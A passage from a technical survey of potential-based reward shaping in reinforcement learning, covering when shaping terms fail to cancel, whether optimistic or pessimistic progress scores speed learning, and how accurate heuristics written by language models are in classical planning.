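It may seem more natural to pay the plain change in the score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), than to multiply one of the two terms by γ. Without the γ, however, the terms no longer cancel. Arriving at s₁ brings Φ(s₁), but leaving it one step later costs only γΦ(s₁), so the agent keeps (1 − γ)Φ(s₁). It keeps a similar share of every later score. In an endless task the extra return is

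−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the second part is a weighted average of all the scores after the first. The agent can raise it by spending time in states with high scores. Choosing a γ closer to 1 reduces what the agent keeps on each step but doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that stays at a score of 0.9 forever has an average of 0.9 at any γ below 1.

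Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *Robo-Dopamine* for a robot whose only reward is the change in a model's progress estimate. They conclude that this reward favors reaching a high-progress state and staying there over completing the task, which they call a "semantic trap".

The formula supports a slightly narrower conclusion. If the run ends at a goal with a score of 1, the T-step version of the formula leaves γᵀ⁻¹ in the return, the same amount the robot would get by holding a score of 1 forever after that point. The robot therefore earns more by finishing than by holding a score of 0.9, provided finishing is quick and certain. It stalls if finishing is risky or slow, or if some unfinished state has a score as high as the goal's.

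Consider a robot in a state with a score of 0.9. It can wait, which earns nothing more, or make one attempt to finish. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and otherwise ends the episode in a state with a score of 0. The expected change in the score is

p × 0.1 + (1 − p) × (−0.9) = p − 0.9.

If the change in score is the only reward, the robot should try only if its chance of success, p, is above 90%. Adding a trusted task reward of 1 for success raises the expected reward for trying to 2p − 0.9, which lowers the threshold to 45%. This reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because under the task reward alone waiting gives no reward and any chance of success is worth taking. With γ restored and the final potentials at 0, waiting forever gives a total reward of −0.9 and trying gives an expected p − 0.9, so trying is better by p, just as it is under the task reward alone.

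Omitting γ does not always change which policy is best. In the decoy example, moving back and forth then returns 0.32 instead of 0, but reaching G, with Φ(G) = 0, still returns 0.93. If the goal were 15 steps away through states with a score of 0, reaching it would return only 0.23, so moving back and forth would return more.

Tan and colleagues restore the γ and report that their robots do much better with the corrected reward. But their task reward comes from the same model as the potential. To avoid having a person watch the robot, they give it a reward of 1 when the model's progress estimate reaches 0.95. The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the goal set by the developer's task reward, which here is to reach any state the model scores at 0.95 or higher. If the model gives such a score to an unfinished task, potential-based shaping does not correct the error.

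### Scores that change during training

The proof above assumes that a state has the same score every time, but developers often retrain the scoring model as the agent gathers experience. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may change if the developer pays

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s),

where Φₜ is the potential in force at time t. In Bahrpeyma (2026), *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the restated theorem requires the potentials to remain bounded in endless tasks and to have a fixed value, normally 0, at the end of finite ones. The agent gains a number on arriving at a state and loses the same number on leaving, so the sum telescopes as before. It makes no difference why the potential changed.

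A programmer might instead score both states of a step with the current version of the model, paying γΦₜ(s′) − Φₜ(s). The arrival at a state and the departure from it then use different versions, which leaves

γᵗ[Φₜ₋₁(sₜ) − Φₜ(sₜ)]

in the return. The agent makes a profit in any state whose score falls between the two versions. Storing each score on arrival and using it again on departure removes the problem, and it halves the number of calls to the model.

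Storing the score also helps when a fixed model gives varying answers. Without a stored score, the program queries the model twice about the same state, once when the agent arrives and again when it leaves. If both answers come from the same distribution, their difference averages out to zero, so the goal is unchanged and the reward is only noisier. But if the model systematically gives lower scores the second time, perhaps because its prompt now includes a longer history, the agent gets a net bonus for passing through the state.

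Many learning programs store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, which can also cause a mismatch. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the rewards of stored steps. If the program recomputes only the score on arrival with a newer model, the terms no longer cancel. If it recomputes both scores with the same current model, the result is valid shaping for that model. But the agent then learns from a reward that keeps changing, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will settle on a good policy.

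### Advice about actions

A developer might ask a model which action is promising instead of how far along the agent is. This gives a potential Φ(s,a) that depends on the action as well as the state. Wiewiora and colleagues proposed the corresponding shaping reward in 2003:

γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The sum still telescopes, but what remains is −Φ(s₀,a₀), and the agent does choose a₀.

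Suppose one action leads to a task return of 1 and another to 0.9, and the model correctly scores the first higher, at 0.5 versus 0.2. The shaped values are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so an agent that chooses the action with the higher shaped value will choose the worse one. To choose correctly, the agent has to add the score Φ(s,a) back to each shaped value before comparing actions.

In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to extend the guarantee to arbitrary advice, such as a reward of 1 for every move to the right. Their method learns a potential Φ whose discounted change matches the advice, and trains the agent on that change. They argued that if Φ starts at zero everywhere, the agent has nothing to add back. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that this argument fails because the method learns Φ while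 the agent is acting. By the time the agent returns to a state, Φ is no longer zero there, and the agent must add back the current potential, not the initial one. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, summarize the result by noting that the first action in a run is safe but later ones may not be.

The original method could not have worked. Once the program has learned Φ accurately, the shaping reward on each step equals the advice, so the agent is learning from the task reward plus an arbitrary bonus, which potential-based shaping was supposed to avoid.

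Behboudian and colleagues derived the correction and confirmed that it preserves the optimal policy, but in their experiments good advice no longer sped up learning once they applied it. They proposed leaving the reward unchanged and biasing the agent's choice of action toward the advice, with a bias that shrinks to zero during training. The final policy then depends only on the task reward, provided enough training remains after the bias reaches zero.

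In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce ADOPS, a more recent method that lets the bonus keep favouring some actions over others. ADOPS starts with any bonus and changes it only where it would alter the agent's choice. Suppose an action earns 0.2 less task return than the best action but 0.5 more in bonuses. ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 0.3 from its bonus, so the action remains slightly worse. Where the bonus would make an optimal action look worse than it should, ADOPS raises the bonus. They prove that some of the resulting bonuses preserve the optimal policies even though no potential can produce them. This doesn't contradict the converse, because ADOPS's correction depends on the task reward, while the converse concerns bonuses that must work for all task rewards.

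The exact correction requires the optimal task values, and an agent that had those would need no guidance. In practice, ADOPS uses the agent's current estimates of these values. When reward is rare, the estimates contain little information until the agent has succeeded a few times, and the agent most needs guidance before then. Ordinary potential-based shaping preserves the goal without these estimates.

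### When a planner switches subgoals

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies the theorem to a language model that both plans and scores progress. The model divides a task into a list of subgoals, such as finding a key and then opening a door. At each step it rates from 0 to 1 how close the current state s is to completing the current subgoal g, and the potential Φ(s,g) is this rating times a constant. A separate test determines when a subgoal is complete, and the agent then moves on to the next. The model can also revise the plan at regular intervals or when a subgoal takes too long.

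They state that shaping with these scores leaves the optimal policies unchanged however wrong the scores are. Their shaping term is

γΦ(s′,g) − Φ(s,g),

with the same subgoal g in both places. This works as long as the subgoal never changes. Suppose, though, that the agent arrives at state sₜ while pursuing an old subgoal and leaves it in pursuit of a new one. The arrival contributes γᵗΦ(sₜ,old) to the return and the departure subtracts γᵗΦ(sₜ,new). These don't cancel, so each switch leaves

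γᵗ[Φ(sₜ,old) − Φ(sₜ,new)].

The published proof omits these leftover terms, giving the extra return as only −Φ(s₀,g₀) plus a term that vanishes. It also treats the rule for choosing subgoals as irrelevant, although that rule determines when the leftover terms appear.

When the agent has just completed a subgoal, the old score is close to 1 and the new one is often close to 0. The leftover is then a bonus of nearly 1 (times the constant) for completing the subgoal. If every policy completed the same subgoals at the same times, the bonus would favour none of them. But an agent can collect more of it if its actions affect which subgoals it completes, how soon, or how often.

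An unnecessary subgoal can change the best policy. Suppose γ is 0.9, the constant is 1, and final states have a potential of 0. The agent can reach the goal directly in two steps, for a return of 0.9. It can also complete an unnecessary subgoal in its first step and then take three more steps to the goal. This detour earns 0.9 for the subgoal and 0.9³ = 0.729 for the task, or 1.629 in total, so it becomes optimal.

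An audit by Hounwanou and colleagues suggests that such subgoals are common. They had the language model Qwen-2.5 write plans for 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. Its plans averaged eight subgoals, compared with about 3.6 in plans written by people, and about five of the eight matched nothing in the human plan. Many were small movements, such as turning to face a wall.

Revising the plan can create a loop that earns more than finishing the task. Suppose the agent earns 0.9 for the subgoal of picking up a key, then drops the key. Dropping it brings no penalty if the score for opening the door is 0 with or without the key. The agent now has no key, so the model's next revision makes picking one up a subgoal again. If revisions come every five steps, repeating this forever returns 0.9 / (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 2.2, while picking up the key and finishing the task on the next step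 returns 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The loop would earn much less with long intervals between revisions, so the severity of the flaw depends on the planner's settings as well as the scores.

The repair is to use the new subgoal g′ in the arrival term:

γΦ(s′,g′) − Φ(s,g).

The state and the subgoal now act together as one larger state, so the ordinary theorem applies. The agent loses on departure every score it gained on arrival, and the total is −Φ(s₀,g₀). In the example with the unnecessary subgoal, the direct route correctly returns 0.9 and the detour 0.729.

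The repaired reward has a practical drawback. If each new subgoal starts with a score of 0, completing the old one brings a penalty, because the agent loses the score it had built up. A potential that also counts completed subgoals avoids the drop, for example

Φ = (subgoals completed + rating of the current one) / total number of subgoals.

Ng and colleagues used a potential of this kind in 1999, according to Klassen's slides. Their agent had to collect numbered flags in order on a grid. The state recorded which flags the agent had collected, and the potential rose with each one.

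Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result numerically on a task with three states in a row. A "forward" action moves the agent from the first state to the second, then to the last, where it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. A "stay" action gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the first state. With γ = 0.9, they compared all four fixed policies under four potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the reward. Going forward twice was the best policy under all four. Because the task has no subgoals, they could not test what happens when a subgoal changes.

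The check also leaves the final state with a nonzero potential. With Φ = 1 everywhere, Hounwanou and colleagues report a shaped value of 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71. The 0.81 is the leftover γ²Φ of the final state, and without it the value would be −0.1. This didn't change the best policy for any of their four potentials, but it would for others. If the final state had a potential of −2 and the other two had 0, going forward twice would return 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72. Alternating between the first two states forever would return −0.47, so the best policy would be never to finish. Ratings between 0 and 1 cannot produce a negative potential, but the claimed result covers every bounded potential. Nonnegative ratings can still change the best policy in tasks with several final states, as in the early-exit example.

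They also ran a small training experiment in MiniGrid, where an agent had to find a key and open a door. Scoring every step with the language model would have taken weeks on their hardware, so they switched the shaping off. The test for completed subgoals looked for phrases that the model's plans did not use, and the agent stayed on its first subgoal throughout all three runs.

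## Whether optimistic or pessimistic scores make learning faster

The shaping theorem holds for every progress score, good or bad, so it doesn't help developers choose one that speeds up learning. Because no score is perfect, developers also need to know whether scores that are too high do more harm than scores that are too low. Analyses of exploration favour optimistic scores, as A* does, while an analysis of shortened horizons favours pessimistic ones. Each conclusion is correct for the algorithm it concerns, because the algorithms use the score for different things.

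### Shaping sets the agent's starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first appeared in 2003) compares two agents that use Q-learning, a temporal-difference method with a separate estimate Q(s,a) for every action in every state. The first agent starts from estimates Q₀(s,a) and receives the shaping bonus. The second starts from Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. If both agents have the same experiences, their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s).

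The proof looks at a single update. Q-learning corrects an estimate in proportion to its error, which is the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, minus the current estimate. Writing Q for the first agent's estimates, the second agent's error is

r + γ[maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)].

Grouping the two potentials with r turns this into the first agent's error, including the shaping bonus. Both agents therefore make the same correction, and their value estimates still differ by Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, it doesn't affect which action looks best or by how much, so the agents behave identically under all the usual rules for choosing actions.

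A potential is therefore a first guess at the value of each state. (With a neural network in place of a table of estimates, Grześ and Kudenko (2009), in *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prefer shaping, because training quickly overwrites initial values while the bonus stays the same.)

A score that is too low can stop the agent from collecting the experience that would correct it. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent has two actions at the start S. Going left ends the episode with a reward of 0.3. Going right leads to A, and the next step reaches the goal for a reward of 1, so going right is worth 0.9. The model scores S at 0.5 and A at only 0.2. For simplicity, each new estimate replaces the old one completely, and the agent always chooses the action with the higher estimate.

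Both actions at S start with an estimate of 0.5. Suppose the agent first goes right. Its estimate for right falls to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and it then reaches the goal, which raises the estimate for A to 1. In the second episode, the estimate for left is still 0.5, so the agent goes left and lowers it to 0.3. From then on the agent always goes left, because 0.3 is higher than 0.18. It now has the correct value for A, but it would need to go right once more to use it.

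If the model had scored A at 1.2 instead, which is also far off, the first trip would have raised the estimate for going right to 1.08. The agent would have gone right again, corrected the estimate to 0.9, and kept going right.

Random exploration eventually fixes the first case. An agent that picks a random action 10% of the time goes right in one episode out of 20, but it would almost never get through a long chain of such choices. Wiewiora concludes more generally, from earlier work on goal-reaching tasks, that an agent whose estimates start below the optimal values may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal, and that optimistic estimates keep this time polynomial if actions have predictable results.

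### The case for optimism

Some algorithms explore by design instead of relying on random actions. One of them, R-max, which Grześ and Kudenko describe in detail, builds a model of the environment as it goes.

1. Assume that every action in every state leads straight to the goal and earns the highest possible reward.
2. Compute the best policy under these assumptions, and follow it.
3. Count the results of each action. Once the agent has tried an action m times in a state, replace the assumption with the observed averages and compute the policy again.

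R-max treats every untried action as excellent, so it either earns a high reward or learns something. This guarantees that the number of steps on which it acts clearly worse than optimally grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas ordinary Q-learning with random exploration has no such guarantee.

The drawback is that R-max investigates everything, including regions that any observer could dismiss. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapted shaping to algorithms of this kind. In effect, an untried action in state s now counts as worth Φ(s) instead of the maximum, so the agent can skip regions with low scores. As Grześ and Kudenko report the result, R-max keeps its guarantee if

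Φ(s) ≥ maxₐ Q(s,a)

in every state, where Q is the true optimal value. This is admissibility again, with value in place of cost. If Φ(s) were too low, the agent might dismiss an action before trying it m times and never discover the mistake.

Grześ and Kudenko obtain such a potential by solving an easier problem. For a robot in a maze, they assume that there are no walls and every move succeeds. The value of a state in this imaginary maze is never lower than its value in the real one. Their program then updates the imaginary maze from experience. These updates could occasionally make a value too low, so the program restores some of the optimistic assumptions if the agent goes many episodes without learning anything new. There is no similar reason to expect a language model's progress score to be high enough.

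The guarantee is also limited evidence of fast learning. Rao and Whiteson point out in *V-MAX* that R-max performs poorly in practice because its early exploration in each state is random.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) make a more recent case for optimism in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*. They measure learning by regret, the total reward an agent loses during training compared with acting optimally from the start. Their agent uses a form of Q-learning that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. If the potential is at least V* everywhere but no higher than the episode length H (with rewards of at most 1), their bound on regret improves from order H⁶ to order H⁵ for actions that the potential helps rule out. With 100-step episodes, the bound for these actions is 100 times smaller, though actual regret may change by much less.

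Li and colleagues compute potentials from recordings of other agents that could see something the learner can't. In one example, a walking robot has a true value of 5.0 when unstable and 5.5 when stable. Ordinary methods give 10 for both when applied to a skilled demonstrator's recordings. Applied to an unskilled demonstrator's recordings, they give −23 and −42, which makes stability look harmful. Li and colleagues instead assume the best possible outcome whenever the demonstrator chose a different action. This gives 9.0 and 9.5, which are much too high but correctly favour stability by 0.5.

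In grid worlds with wind and lava, agents learned faster with these upper bounds than with the minimum, average or maximum of the values taken directly from recordings. In an open grid without lava, all the potentials did about equally well. The lava results are only partial evidence that optimism helps, because the potentials that did worse also ranked the routes badly. Some recordings came from an agent that crossed a dangerous northern route only when the wind dropped, so the values taken from them overrated that route for a learner that couldn't sense the wind.

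### The case for pessimism

Cheng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion when the agent learns from the reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) with the smaller discount factor λγ. They call a heuristic pessimistic if it never overestimates V*, and argue that inadmissible heuristics are desirable for learning, unlike for planning.

Their main theorem splits the loss of any policy π, measured by the original task reward, into two parts:

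V* − V^π = regret + bias.

Here regret means the loss from not having solved the shortened problem, not the total loss during training. The bias is the loss from solving the shortened problem instead of the original. Lowering λ makes the regret easier to reduce but can increase the bias. If h = V*, the bias is zero for every λ.

If h is always within ε of V*, possibly after adding a constant to it, they show that the bias is at most

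(1 − λγ)² ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, the bound is (0.505 / 0.01)² ε, or about 2,550ε. Rewards between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 100 at this discount, so the bound is useless unless ε is below about 0.04. An earlier line of their proof gives a much tighter bound, which simplifies to 2(1 − λ)γε / (1 − γ). This is 99ε here and correctly falls to zero at λ = 1. Even so, if the only reward is 1 at the goal, the score would have to be within about 0.01 of V* for the tighter bound to help, which is too much to expect of a language model.

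A more detailed bound explains the preference for low estimates. It combines two sums. The first measures how far h falls below V* along the optimal route, discounted by the small factor λγ. The second measures how far h rises above the best achievable value in the shortened problem, over the states the agent visits, discounted by the original γ. With the same numbers, an estimate that is 0.1 too low all along the optimal route adds at most 0.098 to the bound, while one that is 0.1 too high wherever the agent goes adds up to 4.95.

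The second sum can't add anything if h is *improvable*, which means that in every state

maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γE h(s′) ] ≥ h(s).

In other words, some action has a one-step lookahead value at least as high as the state's own estimate. The true value of any policy, even a bad one, meets this condition. So does h = 0 when rewards are never negative. The decoy D from the previous section violates it, because its score is 0.6 and its only exit leads to a state with a score of 0.

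If we use h as a shaping potential, h is improvable when at least one action in each state has an expected shaped reward of zero or more, and consistent when no action has an expected shaped reward above zero. V* meets both conditions, and the best actions then have an expected shaped reward of exactly zero.

A pessimistic heuristic can still be unhelpful, as an example from Cheng and colleagues shows. An agent starts at the third of ten states in a row. There is a small reward nearby on the left, while going right incurs a penalty of 0.2 at first but brings more reward in the long run. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is always to go right. With λ = 0.5, the agent found this policy when the heuristic was the value of a policy that moves at random, but not when it was the value of a short-sighted policy. Both heuristics are values of real policies, so both are pessimistic and improvable. The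 random policy gets less reward from the starting state than the short-sighted one, but its values rise and fall along the row as V* does.

In simulated robot tasks, the developers added the shortened-horizon method to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and ran 30 random seeds. One task was to move an arm's tip to a target, with a reward of −1 on every step until it got there. The heuristic was based on distance to the target. Plain SAC did poorly, as did SAC with the same heuristic as a shaping potential, while the shortened-horizon method learned the task quickly. In four other tasks, the developers fitted a heuristic to returns from earlier training runs. The method usually sped up learning in these tasks too, although the gain was small for a running robot called HalfCheetah, and it may have led to a worse final policy for a swimming robot.

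Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues suggest two reasons: shaping changes the size of the rewards and values, to which SAC is very sensitive, and it doesn't shorten the horizon. For a hopping robot, performance was best when λ stayed close to 0.95 and dropped when they raised it above 0.98, which supports the second reason. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since they tuned the λ schedule separately for each task and heuristic, and a shifted or rescaled potential might have done better.

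### Why both can be right

In Q-learning and R-max, the score is a temporary assumption that experience replaces. The agent visits states whose scores are too high and corrects them, which takes time, but it may never visit states whose scores are too low. In the shortened-horizon method, the score is part of the reward, and the agent receives it on every visit while λ is below 1, so visiting a state doesn't correct an inflated score.

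| Method | Role of the score | If it is too high | If it is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with shaping | First estimate of value | Extra exploration, then correction | The agent may avoid a good state |
| R-max with shaping | Assumed value of little-tried actions | Extra exploration, then correction | The guarantee no longer holds |
| Shortened horizon | Part of the reward until λ = 1 | The agent may settle there | Little harm if nearby states keep the right order |

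The shortened-horizon method can therefore distort the goal while λ is below 1. In the decoy example with λ = 0.2, going back and forth between S and D returns 0.45 under the altered reward and the route to the goal returns 0.40, so the best policy is never to finish. At λ = 0.3, the returns are 0.41 and 0.46, so finishing is best. A developer who doesn't know the λ at which finishing becomes best can be sure of keeping the original goal only by raising λ to 1. The hopping robot did well on the task reward with λ nearly constant at 0.95, but that setting doesn't guarantee that the original goal is preserved.

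The overall level of the score also matters in Q-learning but not in the shortened-horizon method when the task never ends. In such a task, adding 10 to every value of h changes nothing in the shortened-horizon method, because every course of action gains the same amount. Adding 10 to every starting estimate in Q-learning can turn a pessimistic agent into a very optimistic one. The case for pessimism therefore depends on how a state's score compares with its neighbours' scores, while the case for optimism depends on the score's absolute level.

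### How the discount changes a score's meaning

An accurate progress score can be optimistic or pessimistic when used as a potential, depending on the discount factor γ. Suppose a model correctly rates a task as 50% done with 20 steps left, and the only reward is 1 on the last of those steps. The optimal value is then γ¹⁹. A potential of 0.5 is pessimistic if γ = 0.99, where the optimal value is 0.83, but optimistic if γ = 0.9, where it is 0.14. The potential equals the optimal value only when γ is about 0.964.

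Task length has a similar effect. With γ = 0.99, a score that rises evenly over 40 steps stays below V* until the end. A score that rises evenly over 200 steps starts below V* but is above it by the halfway point, where the score is 0.5 and V* is 0.37.

On long tasks, the shaping bonus can also be negative even when the score rises. Müller and Kudenko show that this happens when the rise is smaller than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. In the 200-step task, each step adds 0.005, so once the score passes about 0.5, the agent gets a small penalty for almost every step. These penalties don't change the best policy, but an agent whose value estimates all start at zero will begin to prefer actions it hasn't tried. Müller and Kudenko propose a potential that grows exponentially, so that each improvement multiplies it by more than 1/γ.

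Whether a starting estimate of zero is optimistic depends on the task reward. If success gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, zero is at or below V*. If every step gives a reward of -1, V* is negative and zero is optimistic. Gehring, Asai and colleagues chose the second form in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* because an optimistic start tends to produce better exploration.

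They used distance estimates from planning programs as potentials, and found that even a perfect distance needs conversion. If h steps remain and each costs 1, the discounted value is

−(1 − γʰ) / (1 − γ),

not −h. For 20 steps this is −18.2 with γ = 0.99 and −8.8 with γ = 0.9, so using −20 as the potential would be pessimistic in both cases. They apply the formula to the estimated distance before using it. A developer could do the same with a language model's answer, but would need an estimate of the number of steps left, because a percentage isn't enough.

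### Shifting the potential by a constant

Developers can raise or lower a whole potential without changing how it ranks states. Such a shift explains why Müller and Kudenko's agents did so badly with V* as the potential when their action values started at 1 or −1. By Wiewiora's result, these agents in effect started at V* + 1 and V* − 1.

In the first case, every action looks far better than it is. The 25-by-25 grid has about 2,500 combinations of state and action, so 100,000 training steps allowed an average of only 40 tries for each. The later grid experiments used γ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1. With those values, the first try of an optimal action lowers its estimate by just 0.005.

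In the second case, almost anything the agent tries first looks like an improvement. In a state where V* is 0.3, for example, a step away from the goal has a shaping bonus of about −0.03, but the update also replaces −1 with a discounted −1, which is −0.95. The estimate therefore rises, and the agent repeats the bad step instead of trying another. Müller and Kudenko conclude that the best starting value here is just below zero. An optimal action's estimate then rises as soon as the agent tries it, while a worse action's estimate falls.

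They turn this into a rule for any potential. Let Q_init be the common starting value and r the usual reward per step. An action that raises the score should also raise its own estimate, which requires

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q_init.

This is a strict version of the improvable condition, applied to the starting estimate Q_init + Φ. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-final state, with b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r, removes the influence of r and Q_init. This adds b to the reward for each ordinary step. For γ = 0.95, a starting value of 1 and no reward per step, the shift is −1, which cancels the starting value. For the same γ, a starting value of 0 and a reward of −1 per step, the shift is −20, the value of never reaching the goal.

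In grid worlds with a reward only at the goal, they tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1. With each, only the shift given by the formula led to the optimal route within 250,000 steps. With a reward of −1 per step, again only that shift worked, but some runs failed even with it. Final states must keep a potential of 0, so a run that ended at the time limit received a bonus of about 20 from the shift alone. Some agents learned to return to the place where time had run out. The bonus doesn't change the goal, but it misled these agents early in training and they didn't recover.

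The shift also helped a neural-network agent called DQN. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley and each step gives a reward of −1, the agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1. It did best with b = 1, which cancels the −1 reward. In Cart Pole, where each step of balancing a pole gives a reward of 1, the agent did better with b at or below zero than without shaping, but with positive b it could not balance the pole for any length of time.

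These results favour starting low, which seems to conflict with Wiewiora's warning. But the grid potential was based on the exact distance to the goal. When a potential ranks states this well, an agent benefits from committing to the first action that raises it, much as greedy search works well when its estimate ranks states correctly. When the ranking contains mistakes, the agent also commits to actions that are wrongly ranked high, and only random exploration can lead it to better ones. A higher starting level makes the agent try more alternatives before committing, so developers should set it higher when they trust the score's ranking less.

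### How much faster learning can get

Even an ideal potential may not help much if the agent already explores well. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (Dai and Walter, 2019) studies endless tasks in which the agent maximizes its average reward. Each step has a shortfall, which is the maximum reward minus the reward received. Dai and Walter measure a task's difficulty by the expected total shortfall of getting from one state to another by the best route, for the pair of states where this total is largest. For UCRL2, an algorithm that explores optimistically as R-max does, the bound on regret grows in proportion to this measure.

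They prove that shaping can at most halve or double the highest cost of getting from one state to another. A potential that lowers the cost of going from s to s′ raises the cost of going back by the same amount, so the round-trip cost stays fixed. The higher-cost direction must therefore account for at least half of the round-trip cost, whatever the potential. In their two-state example, the two directions cost 2.2 and 2.0, and the best potential makes both 2.1, a reduction of only about 5%. If the cost of going back were almost zero, shaping could reduce 2.2 to about 1.1.

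The bound on the number of steps needed for a given average performance depends on the cost squared, so halving the cost also cuts that bound to a quarter. The theorem assumes that shaped rewards stay within the original range and that the best possible average reward is below the maximum. Dai and Walter caution that shaping might help more with discounted rewards or with an algorithm that explores at random. In Wiewiora's exponential case, for example, shaping can speed up learning by far more than a factor of two, because the agent would otherwise have to find a long sequence of correct actions by chance.

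Using the score for something other than a potential can also get around this limit. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exploring agent an estimate Ṽ of the optimal value V*. The estimate may be too low, as long as V* ≤ βṼ everywhere for some known multiplier β. The agent uses Ṽ to set the size of its exploration bonuses and caps its own value estimates at βṼ. It stops trying an action once it has tried it often enough to see that even the capped value of the next state can't make the action worthwhile. It also never has to explore states that only such actions lead to.

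In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on the left, this can remove the right half from the search. Gupta and colleagues prove a regret bound whose main term depends on the number of remaining states instead of the total number. That term also grows with H·β·max Ṽ instead of H². If the only reward is 1 at the goal and H is 100, this replaces one factor of 100 with a number close to β. However, an ordinary algorithm should get much of the same gain if it is given the fact that returns can't exceed 1.

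Their simulations fit the theory. The agent gained much more in a maze with a useless second corridor than in one with a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Capping the values usually helped more than adjusting the bonuses. When β was large, meaning the estimates were less accurate, the benefit shrank in the corridor mazes but hardly changed in an open grid. The agent could also choose β during training, and its results were close to those with a known β unless β was large.

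They made these estimates by multiplying V* by random factors, so the errors were independent from state to state and stayed within the limit set by β. A language model's errors are more likely to affect many similar states at once. Raw progress scores also break the requirement at the start of a task, where the score is 0 but V* is not, because multiplying 0 by any β still gives 0. A score of 0.5 where V* is 0.83 requires a β of only about 1.7, but if a model mistakes a nearly finished task for an untouched one and scores it at 0.01, β would have to be close to 100.

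## How accurate the models' estimates are when checked directly

How much these results matter in practice depends on how large a model's errors are and where they occur. Researchers can measure some of this without training an agent. In planning problems with exact rules, they can run a search program with a heuristic a model wrote, or prove that the heuristic never overestimates. Videos of robots have no exact rules, so researchers compare the model's scores with the order of the frames or with human labels.

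### Heuristics that models write for greedy search

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write heuristics as Python programs. Each program covers one *domain*, a family of tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions, such as stacking blocks. The prompt contained a formal description of the domain, two training tasks, example heuristics for two other domains, and a note that the heuristic need not be admissible, since only greedy best-first search would use it.

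They sent the same prompt 25 times per domain, ran the search with each resulting program on 99 training tasks, and kept the program that solved the most. Then they tested it on 90 new tasks per domain, most of them much larger, with 30 minutes for each. In the block-stacking domain, the largest task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in testing. A bad heuristic could waste time but not produce an invalid plan, because the search applies only legal actions.

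With heuristics written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, a Python planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks across eight domains. It solved between 283 and 305 with heuristics from each of three other language models, and 214 with those from a small model distilled from R1. It solved 120 without guidance and 243 with FF, a standard heuristic that works in any domain. In a much faster C++ planner, the best of six standard heuristics solved 324, and a statistical method that learns a heuristic for each domain solved 371.

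These totals depend on how good a program's estimates are and how quickly it computes them. In a domain about planetary rovers, FF gave better guidance per state, but R1's heuristic was faster to compute and solved 32 tasks to FF's 28. In Floortile, where robots paint a floor without trapping themselves, R1's heuristic solved 4 tasks and FF solved 10.

The estimates can also be far too high. In the Spanner domain, a worker walks along a one-way corridor to a gate, picking up spanners on the way, and each spanner can tighten one nut at the gate. For every nut whose spanner the worker carries, R1's heuristic adds the distance to the gate plus 1. If the worker has three spanners, three nuts are loose and the gate is 10 steps away, the estimate is 3 × 11 = 33. The worker actually needs 13 actions, because the walk happens only once. Every step toward the gate still lowers the estimate, and greedy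 search uses only the order of the estimates. R1's heuristic solved 70 of the 90 Spanner tasks, while FF and the other language models' heuristics each solved 30.

### A heuristic with a machine-checked proof

LeanPlan, which Pereira and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for the shortest plan, so it needs an admissible heuristic. Its Spanner heuristic adds the number of loose nuts, the number of spanners still missing and the distance to the gate. In the example above, this gives 3 + 0 + 10 = 13, which is exactly right.

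In LeanPlan, a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol writes each heuristic in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The agent must also prove that the estimate is 0 at every goal and consistent everywhere, which together make it admissible. A small program at the core of Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent's report. A heuristic that is always 0 would pass this check, so LeanPlan also requires the heuristic to solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and to expand fewer states on the tasks that both solve. On average, the agent took 70 minutes and cost about $17 per domain.

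For a lift that carries passengers between floors, the agent wrote

h = 2|W| + |R| + |F|.

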